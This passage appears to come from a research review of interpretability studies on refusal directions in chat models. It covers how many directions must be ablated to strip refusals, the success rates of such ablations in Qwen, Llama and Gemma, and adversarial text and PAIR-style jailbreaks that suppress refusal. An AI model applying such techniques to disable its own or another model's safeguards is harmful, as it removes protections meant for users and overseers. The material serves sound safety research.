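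| Model | No ablation | Difference in means | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

The last three columns use recursive feature machines. One direction exceeds 50% in the two smallest models and in Qwen2.5 7B, but reaches only 20% in Qwen3 8B and 6% in Qwen3 14B. Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in higher-dimensional subspaces.

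The 50% mark is arbitrary, and moving it changes most of the counts. These are the smallest numbers of directions tested that reach three different thresholds:

| Threshold | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | more than 5 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | more than 5 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 5 | more than 5 | more than 5 |

With a 90% threshold, even the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, needs five directions. Part of its score reflects general fragility, though, since ablating random directions also made it considerably more compliant. The saturation rule that Wang and colleagues use would give different counts again. For Qwen3 4B, the compliance rate climbs from 52% to 83% to 92% as more directions are ablated, so one direction passes a 50% threshold but is far from saturation. Stopping at the first plateau could also give too low a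 count, because the rate for Qwen2.5 7B is flat between one and three directions but jumps to 96% at five.

The figure of three for Qwen3 8B is also uncertain because Winninger did not test two directions, and it depends on the extraction method. Ablating five directions found by gradient descent, as Wollschläger and colleagues do, brought Qwen3 8B only to 34%. Ablating five from another method, which groups harmful prompts by topic and computes a difference in means for each group, brought it to 37%, still below the 50% mark.

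When Winninger ablated only the later directions and left the first intact, the effect was much weaker. But adding the second and third directions to the first raised the success rate in Qwen3 8B by 42 percentage points, about twice what the first achieved alone. Perhaps the model refuses when the combined signal along several directions is strong enough, and removing only the largest part leaves just enough to trigger a refusal.

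Steering gives a lower count of directions than suppression does. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second induced some refusals but soon made the model write nonsense, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. Only suppression supports counting three directions in Qwen3 8B, and that would not satisfy the definition that Wang and colleagues use.

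### Does the count grow with model size?

Larger models were harder to change within the Qwen3 family, but this pattern does not hold elsewhere. In the 2024 results, ablating one direction worked about as well on Qwen 72B as on Qwen 7B. Llama 2 without its system prompt became more resistant between 7B and 13B, but not between 13B and 70B.

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) examined what predicts a model's resistance to direction-based edits, measuring how much such an edit reduced refusals in 24 models in one domain, cybersecurity. Refusals fell by 22.8 percentage points in Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and did not fall in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion. The method of safety training predicted resistance better than model size did. Refusals fell by a median of about 30 points in models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected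 replies, but by only 5 to 8 points in models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

Informal replications on online forums also show no simple trend. One tested seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using 100 harmful prompts and a judge model. Ablating one direction made Qwen3 1.7B comply about 96% of the time, Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B about 90%, and Llama 3.1 8B about 80%. The figure was about 39% for Phi-3 mini, 21% for Llama 3.2 1B and 15% for Llama 3.2 3B. Another post reported a success rate as low as zero for Llama 3.2 3B. In these tests, ablation was far less effective on the two small Llama models than on the larger one. Ablating four directions raised compliance in Llama 3.2 1B only to 36%. These posts were not formally reviewed and relied on automated scoring, so small differences between their figures mean little.

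The strongest evidence against size as the explanation comes from Qwen3 14B. Winninger ablated one direction in this model and got a success rate of only 6%. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), ablating one direction in the same model led it to comply with 91% of harmful requests, and adding the direction reduced its compliance with harmless requests to 1%. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 85 percentage points.

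Refusal is not consistently harder to remove from newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs. After direction-based ablation, the newer model kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one.

### Does reasoning before answering make a difference?

Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B are close in size, but a single direction worked far better on Qwen2.5, which does not reason before answering. A model that reasons has more chances to refuse, because even if an intervention changes its activations at the prompt, the model can still write that the request is harmful and refuse on that basis.

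Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this with a version of Llama 8B trained to reason using text from DeepSeek-R1. They took 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and steered it away from refusal by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction instead of ablating it. Under steering, the model complied with 39% of the requests when it kept its original reasoning and rewrote only the answer, 70% when it had no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning. The reasoning also had an effect without steering, since the model still complied with 48% when steering was off and it was given the reasoning it had written under steering.

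One direction was therefore enough to reverse nearly all refusals, provided it could also influence the reasoning. Keeping the original reasoning fixed would have made refusal seem to need more directions, because part of the refusal came from the reasoning text. But fixed reasoning cannot explain the low rates in Qwen3 8B and 14B, because Winninger let those models write new reasoning after the ablation. Qwen3 1.7B also reasons before answering, and one direction was enough to bring its rate above 70%.

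In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated one direction in each of four reasoning models, including Qwen3 8B. On 487 test prompts, some of them borderline, ablation reduced Qwen3 8B's refusal rate from 60% to 8.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which learned to reason about safety policies, fell from 93.4% to 7%. Both results used directions from the end of the prompt, and directions from the reasoning text lowered the rates slightly further.

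The results were weaker on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored replies from 0 for a flat refusal to 1 for full compliance, and Qwen3 8B averaged 0.60 after ablation. The reasoning version of Llama 8B averaged 0.29 with a direction from the end of the prompt, but 0.89 with one from the reasoning text. Measuring only at the end of the prompt would suggest that one direction was not enough for that model.

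Ablation also did more damage in these models than in the 2024 models. Scores on harmless mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms. After ablation of the end-of-prompt direction, GPT-OSS 20B failed to finish about 40% of its reasoning texts on the 24 requests. Ablating one direction can remove most refusals in a reasoning model, but it may also weaken other abilities.

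### How the direction was chosen

Researchers have found that one direction works in both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each model, they chose the layer by ablating candidate directions and seeing which had the largest effect. Winninger instead chose layers by how accurately a classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts there, and describes this selection as "extremely basic". A classifier may separate the prompts well at a layer where the difference between them doesn't control the reply. If the first direction came from a poor layer, the second and third might improve the result by recovering part of the direction that the method missed, which would make the count of directions too high.

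The prompts may also have contributed. Winninger matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as securing a database instead of hacking into it, and spread the prompts over four languages. This keeps differences in topic and wording out of the direction, but it may also weaken the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. Young cites an experiment in which Petrov found no working refusal direction when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic. But in one of the informal replications, matching made little difference in Qwen 1.8B, so the effect may depend on the model.

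Scoring also affects the comparison. Wang and colleagues count any coherent reply that does not refuse as a success, while Winninger also requires harmful content, so a vague or useless answer counts as a success only under Wang and colleagues' test. Automated scoring also makes errors. Winninger's two judge models agreed on 84% of replies, so differences of a few points in those results mean little. Yang and colleagues compared automated scores with human labels on 50 replies from their reasoning model and found that searching for stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals.

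A direct test would be to rerun the ablation experiment on Qwen3 14B with Winninger's prompts and judges, starting with the direction that produced 91% compliance. If the success rate stays flat after that direction is removed, the earlier experiment missed it, and one direction is enough for this model. If the success rate is still low and rises as more directions are removed, suppressing refusal of those prompts requires removing several.

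## If one direction can be enough, what are the others?

Even in models where ablating one direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, researchers keep finding other directions that affect refusal. There are three plausible explanations. The model may have separate mechanisms for refusing, each with its own direction. The extra directions may represent inputs to a single decision, such as how dangerous the topic is or whether the request is framed as fiction. Or they may affect how the model words a refusal but not whether it refuses.

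These explanations predict different results. If a model has separate refusal mechanisms, it should still be able to refuse through the others when one is ablated. If the directions are inputs to a single decision, ablating one input should stop only the refusals that depend on it, while ablating the direction for the decision should stop all refusals. If they are styles of refusal, steering along any of them should raise the refusal rate by similar amounts but produce different wording. More than one explanation could be true of the same model.

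### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for alternative directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Their gradient search needs examples of target replies, which they generated using the ordinary difference-in-means direction. They ablated that direction to get the openings of compliant answers to harmful requests, and added it to get refusals of harmless ones.

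A single direction found this way works about as well as the difference in means. In Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate was 80.3% after ablating the new direction and 79.7% after ablating the difference in means. Ablating the new direction also lowered the model's score less on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The score fell from 52.8 to 51.0 with the new direction and to 48.7 with the difference in means.

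For a concept cone, the search optimises several perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, …, bₙ together with their mixtures:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The cone excludes negative coefficients because they would push against refusal. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, bounded by b₁ and b₂. Performance tends to drop first at these edges, so the search scores the edges as well as random mixtures.

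Wollschläger and colleagues then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew. This decline was faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5B model's activations have 1,536 entries and the 14B model's have 5,120, so the larger model may have more room for distinct directions that work. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions. The size of a cone therefore depends on how effective a direction must be to count.

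Different directions in a cone seem to work on somewhat different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few attempts, this worked better than trying a single direction the same number of times with random variation in the wording, but the random variation mattered more as the number of attempts grew large.

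The directions in a cone are perpendicular, but they can still overlap with the difference in means. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with it, because the squares of their similarities can add up to 1. If an activation lay along the difference in means, ablating any one of the five would shrink its component in that direction by a fifth. Some directions in a cone may therefore work partly by reducing the component along the difference in means.

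The extra directions may also be specific to English. *Minionese* fitted cones to activations from English prompts, with a penalty for directions that stopped separating harmful from harmless prompts in other languages. Even so, the secondary directions had separations near or below zero outside English. *Minionese* concludes that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional. These cones measure separation, not control over replies, but the result suggests that some extra directions reflect features of the English prompts, which would make them inputs.

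### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

r·(h − v(v·h)) = r·h − (r·v)(v·h) = r·h

This holds only at the layer where the ablation happens. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds 1.5 times the component along v to the component along r. The component along r then becomes 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, but stays at 1 if v has been ablated.

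Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They found a direction that controls refusal and is perpendicular to the difference in means, then tracked both directions through the layers on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, so two perpendicular directions can belong to the same process.

They propose a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions r and v are independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activation unchanged at every layer considered:

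cos(h, r) = cos(h after ablating v, r) and cos(h, v) = cos(h after ablating r, v)

The researchers added a penalty for breaking this condition and ran the search again. They found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each tended to have less effect than the one before, but all had clearly more effect than random directions. A prompt alone could also suppress the first of these directions. The researchers optimised adversarial text partly for this purpose, and it got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

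Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The success rate rose with each added direction. With four directions, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means, and further directions added little. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. They conclude that the independent directions belong to distinct mechanisms.

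This is the best evidence for separate mechanisms in refusals of harmful requests, but not every mechanism can produce a refusal alone. If each could, the others would still produce refusals after the difference in means was ablated, but that ablation has an attack success rate of 79% in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating an independent direction also stops some refusals, even though the difference in means is still present. Both results make sense if late layers add up several signals, as in the earlier example of a model with five directions and a threshold for refusing.

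The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because the independence penalty covers only the first 90% of the layers and the signals could still combine in the last 10%. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all their directions on the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* to look for separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At each position, they checked whether the activations for the mistakes were more like those for refused harmful requests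 or answered harmless ones.

Harmful requests that the model went on to answer still looked like other harmful requests at the end of the request, but at the end of the formatting tokens they looked like the harmless requests that the model answered.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not show whether the directions did different things.

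The researchers therefore changed the task. After each request, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". The table shows the typical results.

| Request | Normal answer | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly | No |
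| Harmful | Certainly | No | No |

For harmful requests, the researchers subtracted the harmfulness direction instead of adding it. Steering with it changed the model's judgment of harm, but adding the refusal direction led to "No" in both cases, even when that was wrong.

A reader of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow and directly trigger words with a negative meaning. If so, what looks like a decision to refuse is partly a style of wording, and the two are harder to tell apart.

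More evidence suggests that the harmfulness and refusal signals can separate. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' behaviour changed but the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same. A detector based on that signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, correctly classified 17.8%. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a similar structure in five model families.

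The harmfulness signal may itself consist of several directions. The researchers' post reports that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a study of how they develop during training in the open model Olmo 3 7B, similarly found that the directions for different kinds of harm remain related but do not converge on one. One would expect this if several judgments of harm feed into one decision. A researcher could then find many directions at the end of the request, even if one direction at the end of the prompt is enough to stop refusal.

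### Features that feed the decision

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions that a model acquires when it learns to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of jailbreaks and harmless requests. The average harmfulness score of its replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05, and the fine-tuned model refused or answered correctly about 90% of the time.

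They then compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and approximated the change at each layer with a linear formula:

h_after ≈ W·h_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes how the shift depends on the original activation. Pan and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to W − I and used the right singular vectors, which are the directions in the original activation that the learned change depends on.

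For example, suppose W − I has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), and the original activation is (2, 1). Ignoring b, training adds (0, 1), because it adds half of the first entry to the second. The right singular vector is (1, 0), the direction the new behaviour reads from. The method is therefore designed to find inputs, and it would be surprising if it found only styles.

The largest direction predicted refusal accurately in later layers. Some smaller ones also predicted it well, though they were nearly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction. To interpret them, Pan and colleagues traced each direction back to the prompt words that contributed most to it, and forward to the largest direction at layer 25. The table shows four directions from layer 14, with words from an example jailbreak.

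| Direction at layer 14 | Words that contribute most | Contribution to the main direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | The harmful subject, "divisive ideologies" | 0.517 |
| 2nd | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5th | "ChatGPT", common in role-play jailbreaks | 0.094 |
| 6th | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The harmful subject contributes most to the main direction. A fictional framing counts slightly against refusal, while signs of role-play count slightly in favour, probably because many of the jailbreaks the model learned to refuse involved role-play.

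Pan and colleagues tested the sixth direction by removing it while the model wrote its replies. This direction responds to a pattern typical of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method whose prompts often describe an imaginary scenario and include an instruction to start the reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Without this direction, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other jailbreaks. Removing the main direction at layer 25 stopped the fine-tuned model from refusing at all. One would expect both results if the sixth direction is an input to the decision to refuse and the main direction is close to the decision itself.

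In a second test, suppressing most of the smaller directions at once also reduced refusal, but it moved the component along the main direction further from its values on harmless prompts. This makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the lost refusals may come from putting the model in a state that ordinary prompts never produce.

The study also covers only what changed during one round of fine-tuning. If the model could already recognise toxic content, the method may not show that ability. Other training data would probably produce other small directions, so role-play and fictional framing are examples of inputs and probably not a complete list.

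### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven concern sensitive content, including hate speech, help with crimes and harmless requests that look harmful. The other four concern requests a model cannot properly answer because they treat it as a person, leave out necessary details, have no definite answer or need abilities it lacks.

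In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The direction for requests that only look harmful is almost perpendicular to the one for incomplete requests, with a similarity of −0.06. Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of request had average similarities of at least 0.95.

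Yet steering with any of them has much the same effect on refusal rates. Gemma refuses nearly everything at the highest strength, which leaves little room for the directions to differ, so weaker steering is more informative. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
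| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Hate speech | 94 / 22 | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 |
| Treats the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |

The directions for sensitive content differ mainly in that they make Gemma refuse everything at a lower steering strength. The trade-off is similar. Steering along "help with crimes" at strength 30 gives almost the same pair of rates as steering along "treats the model as a person" at strength 60.

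The directions differ more in the wording of the refusals they produce. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all its refusals of harmful requests cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals said the request was unclear, and with the direction for inappropriate topics, all cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in other models. In both Llama and Qwen, refusals produced with the first direction most often cited safety.

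These differences could come from the topics of the prompts, so the researchers rewrote the prompts behind some directions to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic. In one case, they turned prompts that invited safety refusals into requests beyond the model's abilities. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites produced small shifts and two produced none. The directions therefore partly reflect the reason for refusing, but steering with one does not reliably produce a particular style of refusal.

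### What the different kinds have in common

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Joad and colleagues used one with 16,384 features per layer. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. They describe these as a shared core, with a smaller set of features tied to particular topics or styles.

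The size of this core is uncertain. If far fewer than 1,000 features clearly distinguish refused from answered prompts, the rest of each list is made up of features with nearly tied scores, and the same irrelevant features could fill out all eleven lists. Most of the lists also use the same pool of harmless prompts, so some shared features may reflect what is unusual about that pool. A steering test gives better evidence for a common mechanism, because directions built from only ten top-ranked features produced a similar trade-off between the two refusal rates, while random features had much weaker effects.

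Better-matched prompts also make the directions look more alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to harm with refusals due to missing knowledge, such as declining to give a fictional person's phone number. It uses 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. Each set has one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of each. Across six models, the two refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest.

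Son and colleagues split each direction into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a perpendicular part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine similarities, so they are not additional evidence. In a separate test, a classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the safety direction contains more of what the two kinds of refusal share.

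According to the researchers, the model first commits to refusing and then, mainly in later layers, specifies why. This supports the idea that some extra directions are styles of refusal. A direction from a late layer may also reflect the reason a model gives for refusing, even if that direction had little to do with the decision to refuse.

### Refusals that survive ablation

If the eleven directions were only styles of one refusal, ablating the part they share should stop every kind. Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction in Gemma and tested it on 47 prompts of each kind that it had originally refused. Gemma no longer refused any requests for hate speech or help with crimes, but it still refused 34% of incomplete requests and 45% of each of the three other kinds that it could not properly answer. Llama and Qwen also refused many of these after ablation, but the researchers had chosen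 the prompts by what Gemma refused, so these results can't be cleanly compared with how those two models behaved before ablation.

They also looked for single directions that worked across all eleven kinds. For each model, the table shows the percentage of original refusals stopped by the best such direction they found.

| Model | Sensitive content | Requests the model cannot properly answer |
|---|---|---|
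| Qwen 7B | 92 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 | 41 |

These are the best of several attempts, and the choice of prompts mattered a lot. Directions built from three prompts of each of the eleven kinds stopped only 35–46% of refusals on average. In Qwen, five such directions stopped between 17% and 64%.

Directions built from only one kind of refusal often did worse. In Gemma, ten of the eleven each stopped fewer than 5% of refusals when ablated. Joad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different kinds of refusal do not share exactly the same direction. But another single direction stopped 97% of Gemma's refusals of sensitive content, so stopping those refusals does not require eleven separate ablations. The failures show that a direction that reliably induces refusal when added can still be a poor choice for ablation.

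The refusals that remain are better evidence for separate mechanisms. Even the best direction in Gemma left most refusals of unanswerable requests in place, much as ablating a safety direction left most instructed refusals in place in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A model may be able to detect that it lacks information, or cannot do what the user asks, without using the signals that stop it from helping with a crime. But a better direction might stop both kinds of refusal.

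### Which explanation fits best

For refusals of harmful text requests, most of the extra directions look like inputs to one decision. The strongest evidence is the selective ablation by Pan and colleagues, in which removing a small direction stopped refusals of one kind of jailbreak and removing the main direction stopped all of them. We would not expect both results if the extra directions were separate mechanisms or styles. Zhao and colleagues also support this view by showing that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

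Differences in refusal style explain why very different directions can produce similar refusal rates when added, but not why some refusals survive ablation. Those surviving refusals are the main reason to think that refusing harmful requests and refusing unanswerable ones are partly separate.

The answer may also vary between models. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes refusal in two stages. Several detectors pick up different concepts, and routes then connect those concepts to behaviour. The study's ablations suggest that whether concepts share a route depends on the model. Models may have backups as well. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which become active only after researchers suppress earlier refusal features. Such a backup would be a separate mechanism, but researchers wouldn't see it in the unaltered model and could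 miss it if they ablated one direction at a time.

The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B remain the hardest to classify. Researchers could learn more by repeating the search with different target replies for different kinds of harm, then checking which prompts each direction affects. If each direction stopped refusals of a different kind of request, they would probably be inputs. If they all affected the same requests, they would more likely be parallel signals that the model adds together.

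## Why would safety training produce so few directions?

Ablating one direction can stop a model from refusing most harmful requests, which is surprising because those requests range from bomb-making to bullying. In August 2026, Labunets traced this to the wording of the training examples, where many refusals open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Training a model to produce the same first word after thousands of different requests changes its activations in much the same way each time, and these changes add up along a few directions. A simpler explanation is that refusing is a yes-or-no decision, which a model can represent with one number.

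### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that a reply's opening words strongly affect whether the reply is harmful. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, although the base model has had no safety training. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to supply the beginning.

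Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of base and chat models at each position in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later. They called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

Researchers have since offered two mathematical explanations. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that training has little to correct where a model already gives the right next token a high probability. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions. Robin Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that penalises harmful replies. If the first few tokens settle whether a reply is harmful, the penalty provides no training signal at later positions. In real replies, later tokens can also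 affect harmfulness, but Young proves that the signal is still weak wherever a token has little influence on whether the reply is harmful.

### From the first token to a refusal direction

These results show which tokens training changes, but not how many directions the change involves. Labunets connects the two by tracing the loss on a refusal's first token back to the activations.

Before writing a token, the model scores every candidate by multiplying the last layer's activation with that token's vector, w, and turns the scores into probabilities, p. The loss for a refusal that starts with token r is −log p(r). The change in the activation that reduces this loss fastest is the negative of the gradient:

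−g = wᵣ − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

This is the vector for the refusal token minus the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities.

For example, suppose the only tokens are "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Before training, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. To make "I" more likely, the activation should move along (0.9, −0.1, −0.8). If every refusal starts with "I", this change is the same for every request, and the table of changes has a stable rank of 1. If half the refusals start with "Sorry", half the changes are (−0.1, 0.9, −0.8), and the stable rank rises to 1.52. It stays below 2 because both changes include the same move away from "Sure".

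Training changes activations only indirectly, through the model's weights, so the actual shift differs from this ideal one. The shift must also reach the middle layers, where the most effective refusal directions are. If harmful prompts all shift the same way and harmless prompts do not, the shift appears in the difference between their mean activations, which is the refusal direction.

Labunets also proves a formula for how varied the refusals' first tokens are. It gives the stable rank of a table with one row per refusal, containing a 1 in the column for that refusal's first token and 0 elsewhere. If the most common first token starts a share f of the refusals, the table's stable rank is 1/f. This is 1.33 if three-quarters of the refusals start with the same token, and 16 if they are split equally among 16 first tokens. The stable rank of the activation changes can be much lower, as the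 example shows.

### Tests on the finished model

Labunets tested the account on OLMo 2 1B by taking one tiny training step on a single prompt, recording how the activations moved, and restoring the weights. Each step trained the model to produce the first token of a refusal, of an answer it gave after ablation, or of random English text. At layer 7, steps towards a refusal moved the average activation along the refusal direction, and the other two kinds moved it the opposite way. The refusal steps had stable ranks close to those of the harmful prompts' activations.

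The main direction of the refusal steps only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56. After Labunets removed the averages, the remaining directions at layer 7 matched about equally well for all three kinds of text, so they probably reflect the prompts more than the refusals.

The test was also run on a model that had already learned to refuse. The easiest way to make "I" more likely in such a model may be to strengthen an existing refusal direction. The test shows that training steps on refusals move activations along the direction, but not that such steps created it.

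In a second test, Labunets kept 80 harmful prompts fixed and paired them with refusals whose openings were drawn from a pool of 1 to 16. The stable rank of the gradients at layer 7 was between 0.5 and 1.9 times that of the first-token table. With one opening, the table's stable rank is 1, so the gradients' stable rank was at most 1.9. With 16 openings drawn at random, the table's stable rank would be about 8 or 9, so the gradients' would be roughly 4 or more.

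Labunets grouped harmful prompts into nine sets by how their recorded refusals began. Ablating one direction reduced refusal slightly less in the sets with higher stable rank. But the sets contained different prompts, and the model's own refusals varied much less than the recorded ones, so differences in topic might explain the result.

### Fine-tuning on varied refusals

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Labunets fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 1B to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying only the refusals. Each copy was trained on refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, used in nearly equal shares. By the formula above, the first-token tables had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. Labunets compared the copies at the first point where each refused at least 60% of the questions.

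The stable rank of the activations rose with the number of openings, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablating one direction stopped fewer refusals. Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. On 40 questions, those are drops of 22 and 15 refusals, so chance could explain part of the difference.

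The copies also started from a model that could already refuse, and Labunets ablated only one direction in each. Varied openings may have spread refusal over more directions, or a single direction may still control refusal but be estimated less accurately by the difference in means. An ablation curve for each copy would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### Did the direction exist before safety training?

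The wording of refusals can't be the whole explanation if base models already have a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues ran base models on harmful and harmless prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction from the matching chat model. The similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. They concluded that safety training repurposes a direction the base model already has.

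Later results suggest that post-training creates most of the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed a refusal direction in the base version of OLMo 3 7B and another in the chat version. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice that of a matched random comparison but far below the 1 that identical directions would give. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* likewise found that refusal directions from base models have limited effect in the trained versions. In OLMo 2 1B, Labunets found no working direction in the base model but did find one after supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model learns to imitate example replies. However, the base model rarely refused, so ablating a direction could not have reduced refusals by much.

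These findings are compatible. If the averages for harmful and harmless prompts in a base model are 10 units apart, a cosine similarity of 0.155 still leaves them 1.55 units apart along the chat model's direction. That could be enough to separate the two groups if the prompts vary little along that direction. Safety training may therefore start from a weak existing distinction and build a mostly new direction around it.

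### A yes-or-no decision needs only one number

The simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on wording, is that a linear rule for refusing needs only one direction, r. If a model decides whether to refuse with such a rule, it computes one weighted sum of the activation, r·h, and compares it with a threshold. Ablating r gives every request the same sum, so the rule can no longer separate them. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, uses the theorem behind *LEACE* to show that, for a yes-or-no label, the one direction to remove is the difference between the two classes' mean activations.

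This argument limits only the number of directions used for the decision. Several separate judgments of harm may feed into that decision, and we can't predict from the argument how many directions they occupy.

Activations vary in fewer ways near the decision to refuse or comply, but still in more than one. At the last token before the reply, Reblitz-Richardson measured participation ratios (effective numbers of dimensions) of 8.6 to 14.7 in four chat models. In the three models with a comparison, the ratio was above 33 at tokens within the text. Refusal also seems to depend on different information in different models. In OLMo 3 7B, it depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while in Llama 3.1 8B it drew on a broader range of moral content.

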